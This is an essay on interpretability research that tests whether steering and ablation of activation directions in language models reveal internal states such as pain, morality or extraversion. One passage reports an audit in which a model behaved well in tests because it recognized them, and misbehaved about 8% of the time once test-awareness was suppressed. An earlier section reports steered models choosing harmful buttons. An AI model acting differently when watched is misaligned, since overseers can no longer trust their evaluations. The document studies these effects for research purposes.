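These results don't show that the vector produces something that works like pain. When offered free relief or a switch connected to nothing, the steered model chose relief 56% of the time, compared with 86% for the unsteered model. When the researchers asked which button was better to press and which was worse, the steered model named the harmful button for both questions on 52% of prompts. This suggests that steering pushes the model to name the harmful option whichever question is asked, and the researchers decline to call that a preference for harm.

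For the ablation test, Tagliabue and colleagues used 100 conversations of the five kinds that had activated the direction most, including insults, gaslighting and repeated rejection of the model's work. They tried four families of removal methods, and compared removing pain directions with removing fear, negative-emotion and random directions. They most trust the weight edit and the removal of several dimensions at once, because only those two brought the extent along the direction to zero or nearly zero. In 24 of the 25 models, the answers were essentially the same as before the removal.

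Gemma 2 2B, the smallest of the models trained to follow instructions, was the exception. Without its pain directions, it sometimes treated hostility as a joke, and answered an accusation by saying that the user seemed to be trying to be funny. This happened in 26 of 100 answers when the researchers removed both pain directions, in 17 or 6 when they removed only one, depending on which, and in none in any other condition. The pattern looks too specific to be an accident, but a result from one small model is weak evidence about other models.

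Tagliabue and colleagues caution against concluding from the null result in the other 24 models that those models don't use the direction, because they weren't expressing any distress even with the direction intact. They mostly agreed with the user or recited that an AI has no human feelings. The conversations did activate the direction, but an ablation can only weaken a behaviour that occurs. Harmful button presses would have been no better as a measure, because without steering, the model chose a purely harmful button in none of 560 first choices across 140 saved hostile conversations.

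The study establishes that adding the direction can lead to distressed language and harmful choices that the models don't normally produce. It doesn't establish whether the models need the direction to express distress. Researchers could test this by prompting a model to play a character in distress, then removing the direction.

### When only reflection works reliably

Ratings offer a better baseline, because when a model starts out rating things accurately, removing a direction can lower that accuracy. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) built a direction for moral value by subtracting the average activation for 48 sentences about bad deeds from the average for 48 about good ones. They had models rate the morality of actions and correlated these ratings with people's.

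Zero ablation of the moral direction didn't reliably change the ratings, but reflection, which the paper calls double ablation, did. Applied at one layer at a time, reflection lowered the correlation with human ratings from 0.92 to 0.68 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers aren't certain why zero ablation was less effective, but suggest that the model may represent morality redundantly or especially strongly.

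A rough calculation supports the idea of redundancy. Suppose the model's moral rating is the sum of a part that passes through the direction, a part that bypasses it, and noise. If the first two parts followed human judgment perfectly, the direction would need to carry about 30% of the signal for reflection to lower the correlation from 0.92 to 0.68. Zero ablation would then lower it only to about 0.85, a change that is easy to miss. If the direction had carried the whole signal, reflection would have made the correlation negative. The calculation ignores later layers, which may have partly undone the reflection.

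This study does much more to rule out the possibility that the direction serves rating in general. The models also rated the size of animals, the temperature of US states and the wetness of kinds of weather, and reflecting the moral direction didn't affect any of these ratings. Some other ratings improved, which general damage to the rating process couldn't explain. The unaltered models tended to rate grammatical sentences as less grammatical if they described wrongdoing, and objects as less valuable if they appeared beside a crime. Reflecting the moral direction raised the correlation between Qwen's estimates of economic value and actual prices from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer.

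But reflection reverses the model's usual moral signal instead of removing it. Bad deeds are then represented as somewhat good, and the harm to the ratings may come from this false signal. Like steering, reflection shows that the ratings are sensitive to the direction. Since zero ablation had no reliable effect, the study doesn't establish that the model needs the direction to judge morality. Baseline accuracy also matters. Reflecting the economic direction didn't change economic ratings, probably because they were so inaccurate to begin with.

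### A behaviour that removal reduced

Before ablation in Jalal-Kamali's experiment, Llama 3.3 70B asked for clarification on 42 of 100 requests that conflicted mildly with common values, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. It gave a substantive answer to the rest. Ablation therefore had plenty of room to lower the rate of clarifying questions. The direction was the average activation just before a clarifying question minus the average just before an answer. Jalal-Kamali extracted it from 50 requests and tested it on the other 50.

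When Jalal-Kamali added the direction with α at −12, −6, −3, 0, 3, 6 and 12, the share of clarifying questions was 0%, 4%, 16%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 86%, and the text stayed fluent. Removing the direction at all layers cut the number of clarifying questions from 21 of 50 to 9. When Jalal-Kamali swapped the two halves of the data and repeated the procedure, the number fell from 23 to 5. The directions from the two halves had a cosine of 0.82. Removing a random direction instead left 19 questions in the first run and 23 in the second. The direction could therefore produce the behaviour and was necessary for it in most cases, though the model sometimes asked clarifying questions without it.

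Part of the reduction could come from a shift that zero ablation shares with steering, because setting the component along the direction to zero also removes its average value. Steering with α = −3 had already lowered the rate from 40% to 16%, close to the 18% and 10% that remained after ablation. If the usual component along the direction was around 3, ablation may have worked mainly by pushing the model away from asking questions. The individual changes fit this explanation, since 14 requests changed from a question to an answer and 2 changed the other way in the first test, and 18 and 0 did so in the second. Removing only the differences between requests should make the model ask less where it had asked and more where it hadn't. A mean ablation would show how much of the effect depends on those differences.

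The random control is also weaker than it appears. Jalal-Kamali describes the random direction as having equal norm, but ablation uses only a vector's orientation, so matching the norm makes no difference. The effect of ablation on an activation depends on how much of the activation lies along the removed direction. At layer 40, activations had a median length of 12.1 in a space of 8,192 dimensions, so the component along a random direction would typically be only about 12.1/√8192, or 0.13. Removing it changes the activation far less than a steering dose of 3. Ablating the random direction still altered the wording of most answers, but when a model always picks the most probable token, one small change can alter everything that follows.

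### Designing a better test for extraversion

Researchers first have to choose a baseline, because a trait's initial score limits how far it can fall or rise. Zeng and colleagues call a trait natural to a model if the unsteered model already scores at least 70 out of 100 on it and strong steering adds no more than 10 points. Removing the direction could lower such a trait a lot, but adding it could raise the score only a little. The reverse is true of traits that the model hardly expresses but steering can amplify. To test both operations on the same trait, researchers can have the model play many characters, from very reserved to very outgoing, so that the baseline varies.

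A control ablation should remove about as much of the model's activations as the real one. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) uses such a control for features that help a model pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Ablating nine selected features lowered accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating nine other features that were active about as often and as strongly left accuracy at 93.6% on average, over 20 random choices. For a trait direction r, the equivalent controls are directions along which activations vary as much as they do along r. If the experimenter uses zero ablation, the activations' average component along each control direction should also match their average component along r.

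The model should also rate things unrelated to personality, as in the study by Cho and colleagues, and answer items about the other four traits. The table shows invented results for two characters who initially score 4.3 and 1.7 for extraversion.

| Outgoing character | Reserved character | Average | Ratings of animal size | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.0 | Accurate | The model relied on the direction for extraversion |
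| 3.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 | Accurate | The removal acted mostly as a steering dose |
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | All the same | The direction serves rating in general |
| 4.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 | Accurate | The model has other routes or doesn't use this one |

The average falls only in the second row, where the characters still differ almost as much as before. An experimenter who looked only for a lower average would mistake this result for evidence of necessity and miss the result that does support it.

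A loss of consistency between items is more informative. Before the ablation, characters who agree with "Am the life of the party" should tend to reject "Don't talk a lot". If the model derives both answers from a state along the direction, removing the direction should weaken the relationship between answers to extraversion items but not between answers to conscientiousness items. Answers to the extraversion items may still vary from character to character, for example because one description mentions parties, but they should no longer vary together.

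Researchers would then need to repeat the ablation while the characters do something other than rate themselves, because removing a state that only affects how the characters describe themselves would have the same effect on the ratings.

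## Does the model use the direction as an internal state?

Suppose that every experiment so far succeeds for extraversion. The vector outperforms its controls at doses where the answers stay coherent, its effect survives changes of answer format, conduct changes along with self-report, and ablation makes outgoing and reserved characters more alike. One could then argue as follows:

1. Adding αv changes the model's activations along the extraversion direction.
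2. When the activations change in this way, the model's answers change.
3. The answers change because the addition raises the model's extraversion.
4. So the model's extraversion causes its answers.

Line 1 is true by arithmetic, and line 2 is what a steering experiment measures. Line 3 assumes that the model has a state of extraversion, that the vector raises it, and that the answers respond to it. Suppose we replaced line 3 with the claim that the addition makes the digit 5 more probable. The first two lines would not change, but the conclusion would be that a preference for a digit causes the answers. Tests of answer format can rule out that replacement, but there are others, such as the claim that the vector favours any option described in sociable words. The case for trait realization therefore depends on line 3, which the causal theory of validity also requires.

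### Changing one thing and nothing else

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who gives patients a drug that itself does nothing. The patients recover through a placebo effect, so the intervention leads to recovery by a route that bypasses the drug.

The philosopher James Woodward excludes such cases by placing four conditions on an intervention I used to test whether X causes Y. In steering, I is the addition of αv and Y is the rating. Whether steering meets the conditions depends on what we take X to be.

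| Condition | X is the activation's extent along the direction | X is the model's extraversion |
|---|---|---|
| I alone determines X | Fails, because the prompt also affects the extent | Fails, for the same reason |
| I affects Y only through X | Holds | Disputed |
| I has no cause that affects Y by another route | Holds if the experimenter sets α independently of the prompt | Holds on the same condition |
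| I leaves the other causes of Y unchanged | Holds | Doubtful, since vectors often change other traits too |

If X is the extent along the direction, steering is a nearly perfect intervention. An experimenter can fix the first failure with mean ablation, which sets the extent to the same value for every prompt. Such an experiment gives excellent evidence that activity along the direction causes the ratings, but this evidence strengthens only line 2.

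If X is extraversion, the second condition is the same as line 3. A digit bias would be like the placebo effect in a drug trial. Trials control for that effect with dummy pills, which reproduce everything about the treatment except the drug. Random vectors are poor controls because they lack the trait vector's particular side effects as well as its supposed effect on the trait. A proper control would contain everything in v except extraversion, and to build one, researchers would already have to know which part of v was extraversion.

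Psychologists have the same difficulty with people. Eronen (2018), in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, argues that psychological interventions tend to be "fat-handed" (they change several variables at once) and "soft" (they influence a variable without fully determining it). Eronen adds that researchers can realistically hold confounding factors fixed only for groups, and that group findings don't justify conclusions about individuals. Experimenters who steer models have more control, because they can run the same model on the same prompt with and without the vector, and can replace a soft intervention with a fixed value. But neither technique stops the intervention from changing several variables at once.

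### A control handle or a representation?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply this kind of reasoning to language models. If adding αv shifts the outputs as α changes, they argue, researchers have found a control handle. Saying that the model *represents* honesty, or has a refusal variable, means that v corresponds to an internal variable the model uses to compute its output. The vector might instead mix several concepts, or work through a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use.

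They ask for three further kinds of evidence. The vector should also work on kinds of input the researchers didn't use to find it. It should act specifically, through a limited part of the activation space. Ideally, interventions on it should also combine correctly with the model's other computations. Trait vectors have a mixed record on the first two. For example, the risk vectors built from descriptions of people changed the model's answers to questionnaires but not its choices in card games, and Bhandari and colleagues' extraversion vector changed neuroticism almost as much as extraversion.

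An example from Joshi and colleagues shows why the third kind of evidence matters. A magnetised iron filing and an unmagnetised one look alike and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, two edits to a model might produce identical questionnaire scores but leave it in different states, so that it behaves differently when conditions change.

Many researchers would reply that they only need a direction that reliably changes the model's behaviour. Nanda and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, defend a similar view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), where they recommend judging methods by success on measurable tasks that stand in for a real goal. Their main example is an audit of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests because it had become better at recognizing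 them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Steering solved a practical problem here, and no one had to settle what the vector represents.

Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a stand-in task is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the stand-in task but fail the real goal. They point to model edits that stop working when someone paraphrases the prompt and steering vectors that are miscalibrated on unfamiliar inputs.

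The audit illustrates their point. If the vector only lowered the model's awareness of being tested, the 8% estimates how the model behaves when it doesn't notice a test. If the vector also encouraged misbehaviour in some other way, part of the 8% is an artefact of steering. So the practical conclusion depends on a premise like line 3.

The pragmatic view is more convincing when the goal is control. A company that wants a chattier companion doesn't need to know whether the steered model has become extraverted, as long as it tests the model in the conversations it will have. The two sides are also closer than they first appear, because Nanda and colleagues warn that stand-in tasks can diverge from the goal, and they accept testing falsifiable predictions, such as those in Line 3, as a suitable task.

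### A register that the model reads and updates

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve describe a clear case of a model using an edited value as an internal state. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder 7B to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. A state has a visible part, which depends only on which moves have occurred, and a hidden bit, which also depends on their order. They used two sets of rules for updating the hidden bit, named Q8 and D8 after the mathematical groups they are based on.

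They then edited the activation at the token where the model had just written the hidden bit, leaving the old bit in the text. They took the average activation for the same visible state with the opposite bit, subtracted the average for the current state, and added the part of this difference that lay in a 16-dimensional subspace to the activation.

A simplified version with two moves, "keep" and "flip", shows how this distinguishes changing the model's state from pushing it toward an answer. Suppose the text shows a 1 and the edit represents a 0.

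| Next move | Next bit if the model uses the old 1 | Next bit if the model uses the edited 0 | Next bit if the edit only favours answering 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip | 0 | 1 | 0 |

After "keep", a changed state and a biased answer look the same. After "flip", they come apart.

In the real task, the researchers scored only cases in which the old and the edited bit led to different next bits. The model followed the edited bit in 80% of cases under the Q8 rules and 91% under D8, but in only about 2% when the researchers made edits of the same rank in random or perpendicular subspaces. When they kept the edit and changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match. It gave the bit that fitted the actual move more often than the bit that fitted the other move, by 57 percentage points under Q8 and 68 under D8.

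The edit might insert a ready-made answer. To check this, the researchers copied in an activation from a real sequence in which the opposite bit had led to a different next bit. The model followed the current move in 80% of cases under Q8 and 90% under D8, and the copied sequence's continuation in the rest. When the model wrote the whole sequence itself, its final answer followed the edited bit in 72% of cases under Q8 and 85% under D8. The basic result was stronger in Mistral 7B, at 93% and 94%.

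Editing one dimension was enough under Q8, and editing two was enough under D8, so a single direction can carry a state that a model uses in its computation. But training had created this state. Versions of the models trained to give only final answers, without writing the intermediate states, stayed at chance. The experiment gives an example of evidence for an internal state, but it doesn't show that ordinary models store personality this way.

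Shih and colleagues also steered the Q8 model with a function vector, an average of outputs from a few attention heads that help with a task. It produced the intended next state in 64% of new examples, compared with 80% for the register edit. Only 6% to 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the subspace that the register edit used. Later layers may have converted it into the same state, but the similar success rates don't show that the two interventions did the same thing inside the model.

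### Why the size of an edit matters

The register edit was about as large as the difference between two states that the model reaches by itself. Steering vectors can be much larger. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theory of what interventions reveal about neural networks, compares steering with copying a value that the model computed on one input into its run on another. If copying values changes the output as predicted, researchers can also control the model. But controlling the model by steering doesn't show that copying would work, because steering may act along a direction in which the model's activations never vary without it.

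Suppose the extent along r is 0 for every prompt, but raising it to 10 makes the model agree with "Am the life of the party". Steering then works, but swapping the extents of an outgoing and a reserved character changes nothing, because both are 0. The direction therefore can't explain why the two characters answer differently.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that several common interventions push activations outside their natural range. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can activate pathways that are normally dormant. The paper offers a way to reduce these departures but no principled way to tell which ones are harmful. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) concludes that without a way to tell, a successful intervention may or may not support a claim about how the model ordinarily works.

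Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that almost surely no prompt produces exactly the same activations as steering. There are only countably many prompts, so they produce only countably many points in a continuous activation space, and a steered activation has probability zero of landing on one. The proof covers difference-in-means vectors. Even a vector designed to match a prompt's activation at one token will fail to match at the next.

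The theorem is a weak objection to trait realization because it would apply even to a shift of one billionth, which couldn't matter in practice. The same reasoning suggests that the register edit matched no prompt either, yet the model used it. The distance between steered and natural activations is more informative. Mishra and colleagues also searched three models for prompts that would reproduce steered activations, including prompts containing many examples of the behaviour, but even the closest activations they found were still far from a match.

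### Steering at 77 times the natural size

Shih and colleagues measured how much the size of two function vectors matters. Qwen2.5 7B had to turn present-tense verbs into the past tense, and Llama 3.1 8B had to translate English words into Spanish. Each prompt gave ten examples and then a new word. The correct prompts paired each example word with its correct answer ("dog" with "perro"). The shuffled prompts paired the same answers with the wrong words ("dog" with "gato"), so the model could no longer infer the task properly.

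The researchers tried to repair the shuffled prompts by changing the activation at the last token. As a reference, they copied in the activation from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later layer. This made the model prefer the right answer on all 64 test prompts. The table gives the other effects as a share of this effect, measured by the log-odds of the right answer against a wrong answer.

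| Change to the shuffled prompt's last token | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's activation, chosen layer only | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Function vector, full size | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Function vector, natural size | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Natural difference between the prompts, enlarged to the vector's full size | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| Another task's function vector, same full size | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Random vector, same full size | 0.18 | −0.32 |

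The vectors had almost no effect at their "natural size", which is the distance between the activations for the correct and the shuffled prompt at the chosen layer. The vectors that did have an effect were 77 times the typical distance in Qwen and 26 times in Llama.

The vector may not have a threshold at which it starts to work. If its effect in Qwen were proportional to its size, a vector 77 times smaller would have an effect of 0.54/77, or 0.007, which is what the researchers measured. The direction appears to have a small effect relative to the vector's size, whatever that size is, and to succeed because the vector is very large. Ordinary differences between prompts at that layer and token are far too small to have such an effect, so the steering result doesn't show what normally makes the model perform the task there.

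The models may still have an internal state for the task. Copying in the correct prompt's own activation at one layer also failed, so the information that matters may be at other tokens or layers. Later layers could also use the shuffled examples again and undo the repair. The natural-size test is therefore most informative at a place where copying in the natural activation works, as it did in the register experiment.

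Among vectors of equal size, only the one for the right task helped in Llama, so size alone can't explain its success. In Qwen, a vector for another task did slightly better than the right one, although a random vector did much worse. Even Llama's result shows only that the vector's direction matters, not that the model uses it as an internal state.

Another test resembles reversing a questionnaire's response scale. The researchers gave the right answer one of two arbitrary labels, then swapped the labels. Let g₀ be the change that steering causes in the log-odds of label 0 against label 1 when label 0 is right, and g₁ the same change when label 1 is right. Then

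S = (g₀ − g₁)/2

T = (g₀ + g₁)/2

S measures how far steering pushes the model toward the right answer, whatever its label, and T measures how far it pushes the model toward one particular label. In Qwen, S was −0.32 and T was −1.09, so steering favoured label 1 whether or not it was right. In Llama, S was −0.25 and T was 0.23. The vectors evidently didn't carry a general signal for the correct answer. But a vector made for producing Spanish words might not suit a choice between labels, so the negative values of S don't show much about how the vector works in its own task.

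These experiments used language tasks rather than traits, and the researchers deliberately chose one setting per model in which steering worked well. Trait vectors may work at much lower strengths. Kocielnik and colleagues' vectors worked at one standard deviation, and the altruism vector worked at three times the distance between its two group averages. Researchers need to measure this ratio in each study of a trait.

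### A proposed test for extraversion

Even if the vector's effect is natural in size, the vector could be either changing an internal state or pushing the model toward an answer. The register experiment distinguished these possibilities by changing the next move. To test a trait, we would change the situation instead, because the same level of extraversion should lead to different choices in different circumstances. The proposed experiment below applies this idea, using invented numbers.

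The model reads a description of a character called Sam, then a situation, and has to predict whether Sam spends the evening at the club or the library. Suppose the extent along the extraversion direction, averaged over the description's tokens, is 6 when Sam is outgoing and 2 when Sam is reserved. The experimenter gives the model the reserved description and raises the extent on those tokens from 2 to 6. The experimenter doesn't edit the tokens that describe the situation, so the model can use the new value only by reading it from the description's tokens, as it normally would.

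The table shows the probability that the model sends Sam to the club.

| Situation | Reserved Sam | Outgoing Sam | Reserved Sam, edit changes the trait | Reserved Sam, edit favours the word "club" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends are at the club, library is empty | 25% | 75% | 70% | 50% |
| Friends are at the library, club is empty | 75% | 25% | 30% | 90% |
| Equally many friends at both | 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% |

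An edit that changes the trait should make Sam more likely to choose the place with company, and should have no effect when both places offer the same company. We can calculate S and T with the same formulas as before, where g₀ is the change in the log-odds of choosing the club when the friends are there and g₁ is the change when they are at the library. The trait edit has an S of 1.95 and a T of 0, while the word bias has an S of 0 and a T of 1.10. The full difference between reserved and outgoing Sam has an S of 2.20, so the trait edit reproduces 89% of that difference.

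A cruder vector could pass this version by favouring whichever place appears alongside "friends". To rule this out, the experimenter could add an update, such as "The friends have just left the club and gone to the library." An outgoing Sam should now choose the library, although the friends have been mentioned with both places. The test would also need situations that involve other parts of extraversion. In a meeting, an outgoing Sam should speak up more than a reserved one, but both should stay quiet during a minute's silence, where a vector that merely makes characters talkative would fail.

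The experimenter should fix the edit before drawing the situations, so that neither is tuned to the other. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) use a similar principle to compare hidden states in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*. They let the model form a state, then sample the operations that follow, and treat two states as equivalent if they lead to the same responses across those operations. In a blind test on 16 models with known internal designs, their method identified 14 designs correctly. It wrongly reported a shared, reusable state in only one of the 12 models that lacked one. This kind of error matters most here because it would mean finding a trait where there is none.

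The test also needs a comparison that ought to succeed. Copying all the activations from the outgoing description into the reserved one, at every layer, should make the model treat Sam as outgoing. If that works and the edit along the direction doesn't, most of the model's information about the trait lies outside that direction. Changing the activations by the same 4 units along random directions would serve as a control.

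The natural size may also differ between levels of the trait. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that in four settings, steering along the curved surface where a model's activations normally lie gave more natural outputs than steering in a straight line. For Sam, the experimenter could average the activations for each of five levels of extraversion and steer from one average to the next. If only this curved path produced the right choices, the model might have a state of extraversion that no single direction captures.

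Success would most directly show how the model represents Sam's extraversion. A language model can keep track of a character's traits without sharing them. To test whether the model shares this one, the experimenter would have to repeat the test without a character and let the model choose between tasks that involve other agents and tasks it does alone.
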